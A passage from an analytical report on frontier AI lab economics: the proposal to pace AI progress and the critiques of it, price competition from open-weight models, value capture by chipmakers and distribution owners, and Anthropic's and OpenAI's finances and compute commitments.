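| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier AI company | Give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models | Anthropic commits to this alone and asks governments to require it of other labs |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | The whole industry must take part, and some forms of coordination need government support for legal reasons |
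| Global coordination | The US and other democratic governments | Seek agreements with authoritarian governments | Only as far as possible, given how hard it is to verify compliance |

The steps can overlap or happen in a different order. Under the pacing Amodei describes, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training and technical progress would continue. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs spent the time on alignment.

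The plan's supporters include Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic analysis of when competing firms would choose to slow down. The paper also lists more than 1,300 computer scientists who signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools that pacing would require.

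Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but distrusts his proposal, arguing that every part of it benefits Anthropic, which was winning the race when he made it. Karpf is especially skeptical about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and argues that evaluators whom the industry pays as well as those engineers are hardly independent. In his November essay, Amodei moved toward government enforcement by proposing that the law require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, a step already advocated in a White House accord.

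The second step also has a legal problem. Competitors who agree to hold back products can keep prices high, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from joint testing and information sharing even when these are clearly beneficial. A coordinated pause presents the problem "in its sharpest form", according to an article in Lawfare. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

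The suspicion has some economic basis. If every lab released models more slowly, each model would earn money for longer before a better one replaced it, and yearly research spending could fall. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for labs to gain time without sacrificing "commercial advantage". An agreement could raise the labs' profits as well as reduce the danger. The extra profit would help keep labs in the agreement, but it would also give them a reason to restrict more than safety requires.

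A different objection is that Anthropic promises very little until other labs act. It committed only to the evaluators, and the rest of the plan has to cover the whole industry. The company had taken a similar position in June 2026, when, according to the Lawfare article, it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* adds that the company wanted labs in several countries to take part. Any lab can offer to stop once the others have, but if they all wait for someone else to go first, none of them will slow down.

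According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic replies that a pause by one lab would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation the situation requires. A simple calculation supports the first claim. If the leading lab is three months ahead and stops for six, its nearest rival catches up after three months, so the pause delays the frontier by at most three months. The lab that stopped out of caution also loses revenue and influence.

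This reply is a stronger argument against a long pause than against smaller steps. A lab that takes more time over its own model reduces the risk from that model whatever its rivals do, and by November Anthropic was taking some such steps alone. Besides the delayed training and the release pause, it adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before using new models in AI research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes these steps but estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

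A conditional promise is also worth more if the company works to bring about the condition. In a prospectus passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic tells investors it has advocated rules that could slow its own growth. Its record on particular bills is less clear. It opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing considers far weaker. In October 2026, Politico reported that the company was quietly promoting its own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

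Even a firm agreement among the leading American labs would leave out their competitors abroad. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The size of the lead over China therefore limits how long a few secure American labs could wait, however much money they had.

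## The case that profits will go to chipmakers, applications and owners of distribution

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt that frontier labs can become very profitable, an assumption behind the arguments both for and against profitable labs. They describe the labs as "sandwiched" between customers who can switch providers instantly and suppliers who each hold a monopoly in their own layer. In their view, AI may create enormous value, but most of it will go to chipmakers, users and the organizations that put models to work.

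The labs would then not make the huge profits that critics fear or have the financial cushion that supporters hope for. They might not slow down, though, since a company with thin margins can have good reasons to hurry.

### Easy switching, scarce chips and slow organizations

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that labs have trouble keeping customers because their models lack the network effects that keep people on Facebook. A company can switch from one lab's model to another's by changing a setting, and it keeps the data it used to adapt the model.

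Competition then holds prices far below what customers would be willing to pay. Labs charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output tokens) than for those it reads. In the second quarter of 2026, a million output tokens cost $25 from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect that many customers would switch to less capable models if the leading labs raised prices much.

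The labs' suppliers have more bargaining power. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has limited capacity for its advanced N3 process. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI chips took 9 percent of N3 output in 2025 and would take 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts for this capacity and for memory chips, so a newcomer cannot quickly obtain the same supply.

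Nvidia and TSMC could charge even more than they do, but they ration their output instead of raising prices until demand falls. Garicano and Saa-Requejo interpret this as an investment in a larger market that will earn the companies more later. Not every supplier is a monopolist, though, since three companies dominate memory and Google designs chips that compete with Nvidia's.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most organizations would gain little from a slightly better model because intelligence is not what holds them back. A tax agency can use AI to flag suspected fraud, and existing models can do much of the analysis, but the agency must justify each adverse decision legally and defend it on appeal. The scarce inputs are the authority to redesign the work, the organization's own data and the political skill to overcome resistance, and the returns go to whoever can supply them.

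Their historical example is a US program that began in 2009 and spent $27 billion to digitize hospital records. More than a decade later, physicians spent roughly half their day completing records and about a quarter with patients. This is good evidence that organizations adapt slowly, but weaker evidence about who profits, because it isn't clear that hospitals captured much value either while their doctors spent so much time on records.

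Garicano and Saa-Requejo allow for exceptions, since a lab might learn so much from its users that its lead keeps growing, as Google's did in search. They think this could happen in coding but is unlikely in fields such as machine tools, where customers keep control of their data.

### Why similar products sell close to cost

A product's marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. When companies sell identical products, each can gain by undercutting the others until the price approaches marginal cost. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because even two competitors can be enough to eliminate profit.

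Suppose two labs have each spent $10 billion training equally good models. Each unit of use costs $1 to serve, and customers buy 10 billion units a year from whichever lab is cheaper. If both charge $3, each sells 5 billion units and earns $10 billion after serving costs, exactly what it spent on training. If one cuts its price to $2.90, it sells all 10 billion units and earns $19 billion. The other then sells nothing and would do better to charge $2.80.

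Another price cut makes sense whenever the price is above $1, because the lab has already paid for training whether or not it makes the sale. At $1, both labs cover the cost of serving customers but recover none of what they spent on training.

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the sale of access to AI models fits this theory unusually well. At least three labs offer similar models, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers see the similarity. The labs have similar costs, can serve customers almost anywhere and can change prices freely. Routing software makes switching between labs easier.

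They also looked at six earlier industries that required huge investments. Railroads, electricity companies, telecom companies and airlines rarely kept much of the value they created. In the late 1990s, telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Cloud computing and chip manufacturing were exceptions. Cloud companies made it costly for customers to leave, and TSMC gained a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the thin profits of the railroads, electricity companies and telecoms. If he is right, those three industries are a weaker guide to AI.

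A lab can keep its price above cost if its model is better. If customers value the better model at an extra 50 cents per unit, the lab can charge up to $1.50 while its competitor charges $1. The chip shortage raises the labs' costs but also protects their prices, because a lab that lacks the chips to serve more customers gains nothing by undercutting its rivals. SemiAnalysis expects this to keep the labs' gross margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end.

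Anthropic's results don't yet settle who will profit. When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote, the company expected its first quarterly operating profit, of about $559 million, and reportedly a return to losses later in the year. Instead it had an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter. But demand for computing still exceeded supply, so this margin is weak evidence of what prices will be once chips become plentiful.

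### How open-weight models limit prices

Open-weight models push prices toward cost because companies that never paid to train them can sell access to them. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Two days later, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, with Amazon charging $3 per million output tokens and the cheapest charging $2.70. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, had 26 providers in October, according to *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

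Closed models have also become cheaper. In September, Anthropic priced Claude Opus 5.5 at 20 percent less than its predecessor and estimated that typical jobs would cost about 40 percent less, because the model also uses fewer tokens (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, 2026). The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November at $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1 (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That was 20 percent below the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026).

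| Model | Developer | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | $10 |
| Ergo | Amazon | Open | $3 |

In Garicano and Saa-Requejo's comparison, the closed model cost about 22 times as much as the open one. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro and almost seven times as much as Ergo. The gap is smaller mostly because these open models are more expensive, since Anthropic's own price fell only from $25 to $20. Google planned to end an introductory offer on Gemini 4 Argon on December 1 and raise its output price to $20, the same as Opus 5.5's, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

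A cheap model limits what a lab can charge only if customers consider it a substitute. On a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that no previous open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier. But the gap depends a lot on the task. The Korean forum post *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026) reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on one coding test, nearly matching Opus 5.5 at 66.4. On a test that requires rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5, compared with 65.0 for a commercial model.

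Token prices can also exaggerate the savings. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page shows that the model used 150 million output tokens to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million. A model with median token use could charge about $17 per million output tokens and have the same total output cost.

Ergo's results allow a rough estimate of how much more a lab can charge for a better model. On a private set of software tasks, Amazon (2026) measured a success rate of 65.4 percent for Ergo and 85.3 percent for Opus 5.5. If each attempt uses a million output tokens, Opus 5.5 costs $17 more per attempt, ignoring the cost of input. It fails about 20 percentage points less often, so it is the better buy if each failure costs the customer more than about $85. If a failure costs $50, Anthropic can charge at most about $13 per attempt before Ergo becomes the better buy. If a failure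 costs $200, the limit is about $43. Open-weight models therefore restrain prices more for routine work than for work where mistakes are expensive.

They also weaken the labs' control over safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model can modify it and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by removing cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test fell only from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*.

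Garicano and Saa-Requejo want governments to add to the price pressure by having Europe and other "middle powers" jointly fund an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier, so that no lab can lock in the market or cut off access. A commenter who had co-written an earlier proposal for a public European lab objected that independent tests showed Chinese open models falling further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later index score makes that trend less certain, but its results on harder tasks show why the objection matters, since a public model would restrain prices only for the work it could do well.

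### Can thin margins pay for the data centers?

Narayanan and Kapur use a short calculation to argue that the industry cannot make up for thin margins by selling more. Estimates of AI infrastructure investment by the early 2030s range from $4 trillion to $8 trillion. If *I* is the investment, *m* the net profit margin and *T* the number of years allowed for recovering the money, then the annual revenue required is

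*R* = *I* / (*m* × *T*).

Recovering a $4 trillion investment in five years at a 5 percent margin requires 4 / (0.05 × 5), or $16 trillion, of revenue a year. An $8 trillion investment requires $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's economic output.

The required revenue depends heavily on the assumed profit margin and number of years. Narayanan and Kapur call a 5 percent margin generous compared with airlines, which typically earn 2 to 4 percent. At a 20 percent margin, the required revenue falls to between $4 trillion and $8 trillion a year. Allowing ten years instead of five halves that range. Five years may be reasonable for chips, but buildings and power connections last longer.

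A larger problem is that the formula counts the cost of data centers twice, because it uses net profit to cover them. Net profit is what remains after depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its life, so a company with a 5 percent net margin has already covered that year's share. Suppose instead that 45 percent of revenue goes to electricity, staff and other running costs, 50 percent covers the investment over five years and 5 percent is profit. The required revenue is then $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion a year, a tenth of the original figure.

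That is still 24 to 48 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Strict marginal-cost pricing would be worse for investors than a 5 percent margin, because the price would not have to cover the cost of data centers already built.

The calculation also treats the industry as one company. Much of the investment becomes Nvidia's profit as soon as customers buy its chips, and Nvidia keeps that money even if they never recover what they spent.

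### Profiting from another company's invention

Turning an invention into a product often requires things the inventor doesn't own, such as factories, distribution channels, service networks and brands. In 1986 the economist David Teece called these *complementary assets*. If competitors can copy the invention but not the complementary asset, the asset's owner may earn more than the inventor.

Suppose an AI assistant is worth $10 a month to each user of a phone. Three labs could each supply it for $1, but only the phone's maker can build it into the operating system. The labs would undercut one another to win the contract, and the winner would get little more than $1. The maker could collect up to $9 through higher phone prices or subscriptions, even though it did not develop the assistant. If there were only one lab and three competing phone makers, the lab would have the advantage.

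Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply Teece's framework to AI. They think patents protect models poorly and secrecy protects them only for a time. After the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, developers produced a series of improved versions within a month. They think the more durable advantages are computing infrastructure, the ability to serve models to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data and user feedback.

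They expect a few companies that control these assets to dominate the model layer, leaving newcomers to build applications. Garicano and Saa-Requejo instead expect the model layer to stay competitive. Google or Microsoft could make large profits under either forecast, since they own clouds and browsers and can make a preferred model the default. The difference matters more for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to build or rent much of what those companies own.

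Labs have a commercial reason to invest in safety procedures, because a company with a proven testing system can reassure regulators and customers more easily than a newcomer can. Azoulay and colleagues warn that strict safety requirements could strengthen the leading companies for the same reason.

They also describe a "rogue" technology giant that gives its model away to strengthen its other businesses. They had Meta in mind, but Amazon's release of Ergo fits the description. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, reports that Amazon introduced the model alongside a new chip and computing system. Cheap models can increase demand for Amazon's cloud. They also put pressure on Anthropic's prices, and Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic.

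### Siri and Gemini

Apple's purchase of Google's technology for Siri shows how much a distribution owner can get for its money. Apple had struggled to build competitive AI itself and had delayed a promised Siri update. On January 12, 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement published by Google (2026). It said that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's own devices and private cloud system.

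The companies did not disclose the price. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cites an earlier report that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. According to 9to5Mac, the Financial Times reported that the deal is a cloud computing contract that could bring Google several billion dollars over time. The agreement is not exclusive, and Apple tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology before choosing Google, according to TechBriefly (2026).

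Apple would pay Google $1 billion a year, about 2 percent of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute for 2026. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the low price to Apple's skill in playing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic against one another. It also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI chose not to supply Apple because it was developing devices of its own.

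Far more money goes from Google to Apple, which receives roughly $20 billion a year for making Google the default search engine in its Safari browser. PhoneArena's *The judge makes an important change to the Google-Apple default search deal* puts Apple's share of Safari search revenue at 36 percent. If both figures are right, Google, which has the better product, still keeps more of the revenue than Apple, which has the customers: about $36 billion before Google's own costs.

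A US court ruled in September 2025 that Google could continue such payments but could not demand exclusivity, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Gains on US Ruling That Spares Search Deal With Google* (2025). 9to5Mac reports that the ban also covers generative AI, so Apple can offer competing assistants.

Apple also controls many of the safeguards. Apple says it built five custom models with Google, two for its devices and three for servers. It applies its own classification of sensitive content, adds guardrail models for different languages and has people try to provoke harmful answers. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Siri uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers (Miller, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, 2026).

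But Apple still depends on Google for the underlying technology, and its most capable model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Olson (2026) warns in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that this dependence gives a competitor leverage. Apple's ability to switch suppliers is valuable only while several labs have models good enough for Siri. Google's search business can also support its AI research, and a lab without such a business might not survive on similar terms.

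### Labs with less to spend

If customers and suppliers take most of the profit, labs will have less of their own money to spend on training and safety. On Gan's square-root assumption, a lab that can afford only a quarter as much research compute progresses half as fast. But outside investors can fill the gap, and Google can fund its models with money from its other businesses. Low profits might therefore move frontier development toward large technology companies without slowing it much.

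The companies that own the products would gain more control over everyday safeguards. They choose the default model, the filters around it and the actions it can take without asking the user. Some will test carefully, as Apple says it does. Others may choose whichever model refuses the fewest requests, which would give a struggling lab a reason to loosen its model's restrictions.

Product owners have much less control over what happens before release. They cannot stop a lab from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The lab makes those decisions, and it may have fewer safety staff to advise it.

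### Reinvesting to stay ahead

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect labs to put every dollar they earn into the next training run. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training costs have multiplied by roughly 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $14 billion in three years. A lab that keeps its profits instead of reinvesting them lets its competitors catch up.

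Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue. They blame its decision to spend all the scanner revenue on staying ahead. Teece used the same case to illustrate complementary assets, since EMI was a music and electronics company without an established business selling and servicing hospital equipment. For a lab, the first explanation suggests spending less on the race, and the second suggests acquiring better access to customers.

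Reinvestment can produce a fast race with no profits. If the lab described earlier, whose model is worth an extra 50 cents per unit, sells 10 billion units a year, its advantage brings in $5 billion, and it might spend all of that on research. It would then report no profit, but it would still have a large commercial incentive to stay ahead, because it would lose more than $400 million for every month in which a competitor's model was equally good.

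Any delay for safety would be expensive for such a lab, and it would have to take money for safety research from the work that protects its lead. An agreement among the frontier labs would ease the pressure they put on one another, but open-weight developers outside the agreement could still catch up and reduce what the labs could charge.

### Moving into applications

Narayanan and Kapur think Garicano and Saa-Requejo underestimate the labs by treating them only as sellers of models. Labs can also sell products that customers find hard to leave. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic's Claude Code has grown very quickly.

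*Lock-in* can develop when an AI system stores a company's documents, past conversations and custom procedures, which are harder to replace than the model itself. Contracts can also require customers to commit to several years of spending. Employees may lose the skill to work without a particular product, or grow attached to a model's personality, as did the users who pressed OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Narayanan and Kapur's most extreme case is a "digital worker" that learns how every team operates and becomes effectively impossible to replace.

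The labs face strong competition here too. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already buy, so the AI appears to cost nothing extra. Customers can also insist on contracts that let them take their data elsewhere.

Lock-in gives labs more reason to hurry while customers are uncommitted, because each customer they win may stay for years. Once customers commit, lock-in reduces the pressure on their supplier. If switching would cost a customer 80 cents per unit of use, a competitor whose model is worth 50 cents more per unit cannot win that customer at the same price, so the existing supplier can fall behind for a while without losing the customer.

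A lab that owns the application also controls its defaults and safeguards. It can watch for misuse across the whole product and add protections without persuading another company to adopt them. It can also weaken protections with less risk of losing customers. Narayanan and Kapur recommend standards that make it easier to move data and work between providers, and want governments to act before customers are locked in. Those standards would make it easier for customers to leave a careless lab, but would also reduce the profits that might let a lab take more time over safety.

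## Who pays for training, and what they receive in return

Low profits would slow the labs to different degrees, depending on who pays for training now. Anthropic's customers cover nearly all of its costs. OpenAI's investors pay for more than half of what it spends, while Google and Meta can fund their labs from advertising.

### Anthropic's customers now pay for its research

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gave the public its first detailed view of a frontier lab's accounts. In *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, Parekh (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

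Anthropic's compute bill grew more slowly than its revenue. In the first quarter of 2025, the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, and by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic had committed to its capacity in advance, so the cost didn't rise with demand. This arrangement would hurt the company if demand fell, because it would still have to pay for that capacity.

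Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. In the third, its revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it had an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic mainly blames two items. It rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent for the quarter, higher than the 11 percent in press reports before Anthropic filed the figures.

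These accounts show that customers pay for research as well as for their own use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. Zinner puts all compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of revenue, or about $9.0 billion. At least $6.6 billion of compute therefore went to research and other uses that no customer paid for directly, and revenue covered almost all of it.

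Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion, only $9.4 billion less than it had ever raised, according to Parekh. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves.

A company that nearly breaks even needs that much money to cover the future spending it has agreed to, not its present operations.

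### How large are Anthropic's commitments?

Reports published within three weeks of one another put Anthropic's compute commitments at between $276 billion and $901 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the smallest figure, and *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the largest. The figures differ mostly because the reports count different contracts.

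| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
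| $630 billion | Tully | Seven cloud contracts and equipment leases |
| About $800 billion | Parekh and Mowshowitz | Cloud contracts, chip leases and other commitments in the October prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total on November 2 for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same total, updated on November 10 |

Chip leases account for much of the gap. Anthropic has agreed to lease $161 billion of Google-designed chips through the chip company Broadcom. Adding these leases to Kahn's $475 billion gives $636 billion, close to Tully's figure. Adding the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-based capacity due from 2028 brings the total to between $761 billion and $786 billion, close to $800 billion. Counts based on named partners can also miss contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) found a commitment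 of about $11.6 billion in the filings of Akamai, which is not named in Anthropic's prospectus.

Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion is the most complete, but about $213.8 billion of it may never come due. That portion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build, or comes under contracts that one side can cancel. The remaining $682 billion or so is firmer. Tully calculates that 70 percent of the contracts in his total, or $441 billion, are non-cancellable.

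The contract with SpaceX is the largest that Anthropic could leave early. It covers up to $120.5 billion of capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of it. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns a competing lab and could also use this option, which would leave Anthropic without the capacity.

### The growth those commitments require

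Whether a company can pay its bills next year depends more on what it owes that year than on a total spread over two decades. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of $67.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments would slightly exceed its revenue, even before salaries.

Anthropic therefore has to grow. If compute continues to take 58 cents of each dollar, as it did in the third quarter, the revenue required over the 12 months is

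$70.7 billion / 0.58 = $122 billion.

Bringing compute back to the second quarter's 48 cents per dollar of revenue would require $147 billion in revenue. Revenue would have to grow about 25 percent every quarter to reach the first figure and about 34 percent to reach $147 billion. It grew 47 percent in the third quarter, so both are possible. But Cape Fear Advisors also calculates a slower path, on which revenue is only $81.7 billion over the next four quarters and compute takes 87 cents of every dollar. All these figures assume that Anthropic buys no capacity beyond what it has already ordered.

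Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the commitments by the end of 2030. The first year accounts for $70.7 billion, which leaves $380.9 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. If compute takes half of revenue, Anthropic will need about $234 billion of revenue a year, roughly 3.5 times its third-quarter rate. The remaining $449 billion falls mostly between 2031 and 2045 and averages about $30 billion a year, so the next four years are the hardest period.

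Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in future spending. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

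Amodei said in December 2025 that a lab has to order capacity years before it knows what demand will be. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. But Anthropic signed several of its largest contracts after he said this, including all of its deals with SpaceX.

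The commitments give Anthropic a reason to keep growing that depends little on its profits. They average about $5.9 billion a month in the first year, and Anthropic must make the minimum payments even if it holds back a model. A lab with the same margins but no long-term contracts could slow down by renting fewer chips.

### OpenAI spends far more than it earns

OpenAI has grown rapidly without making a profit. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). But Zitron (2026), who obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that it spent $34 billion in 2025. Including items outside its ordinary operations, it lost about $38.5 billion.

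The losses have grown since. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It therefore spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent $1.03. (Both figures include pay in the form of stock, which uses no cash.)

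OpenAI has nevertheless remained a leading lab because investors have funded it in the hope of later profits. It has told them that its revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027.

Investors are becoming harder to persuade. OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round to $20 billion and has given investors more time to commit. At this year's rate of cash burn, $20 billion would last a little over five months. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it intended. OpenAI also has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

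Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and depend on some of the same suppliers, but if investor money ran short, OpenAI would have to cut spending within months, while Anthropic could continue for a long time on the cash it has.

### Advertising pays for Gemini and Meta's models

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, can train AI models even if the models aren't profitable. According to their annual accounts, Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025 and Meta's about $116 billion. Most of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's comes from advertising. A little over a quarter of Alphabet's 2025 operating cash would cover the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026.

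Meta has shown that a profitable parent can support a division through years of heavy losses. Its virtual reality business had an operating loss of about $19 billion in 2025 alone. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders can sell their stock but can't make him stop funding it.

These companies have limits too. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and Meta about $72 billion, and both sold large amounts of bonds late that year. Google also has to divide its chips among search, its own models and cloud customers such as Anthropic. But its decision to train the next Gemini depends on what Alphabet's management thinks AI is worth to the whole company. Low prices for model access could help Google by weakening labs that have no other business.

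Profits from AI models have almost no effect on how labs of this kind are financed, so a policy that reduced those profits would mostly affect OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why suppliers invest in their customers

Ordinary investors receive shares in return for their money. Suppliers can receive more, because the lab may spend the money on their products.

Suppose a cloud company buys $5 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the $5 billion on computing that costs the cloud company $3 billion to provide. The cloud company gets its $5 billion back, reports it as revenue, and has in effect paid $3 billion for shares that would cost anyone else $5 billion. This discount disappears if the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to another customer for $5 billion, so the deal benefits it most when the capacity would otherwise sit idle.

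Microsoft has the longest-running arrangement of this kind with a frontier lab. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies have rewritten their contract several times. In October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent of OpenAI's restructured for-profit company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right to bid first for OpenAI's computing contracts. Later share sales have reduced Microsoft's percentage.

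OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms in April 2026. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20 percent, through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and build them into its own products. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can also sell through other cloud providers.

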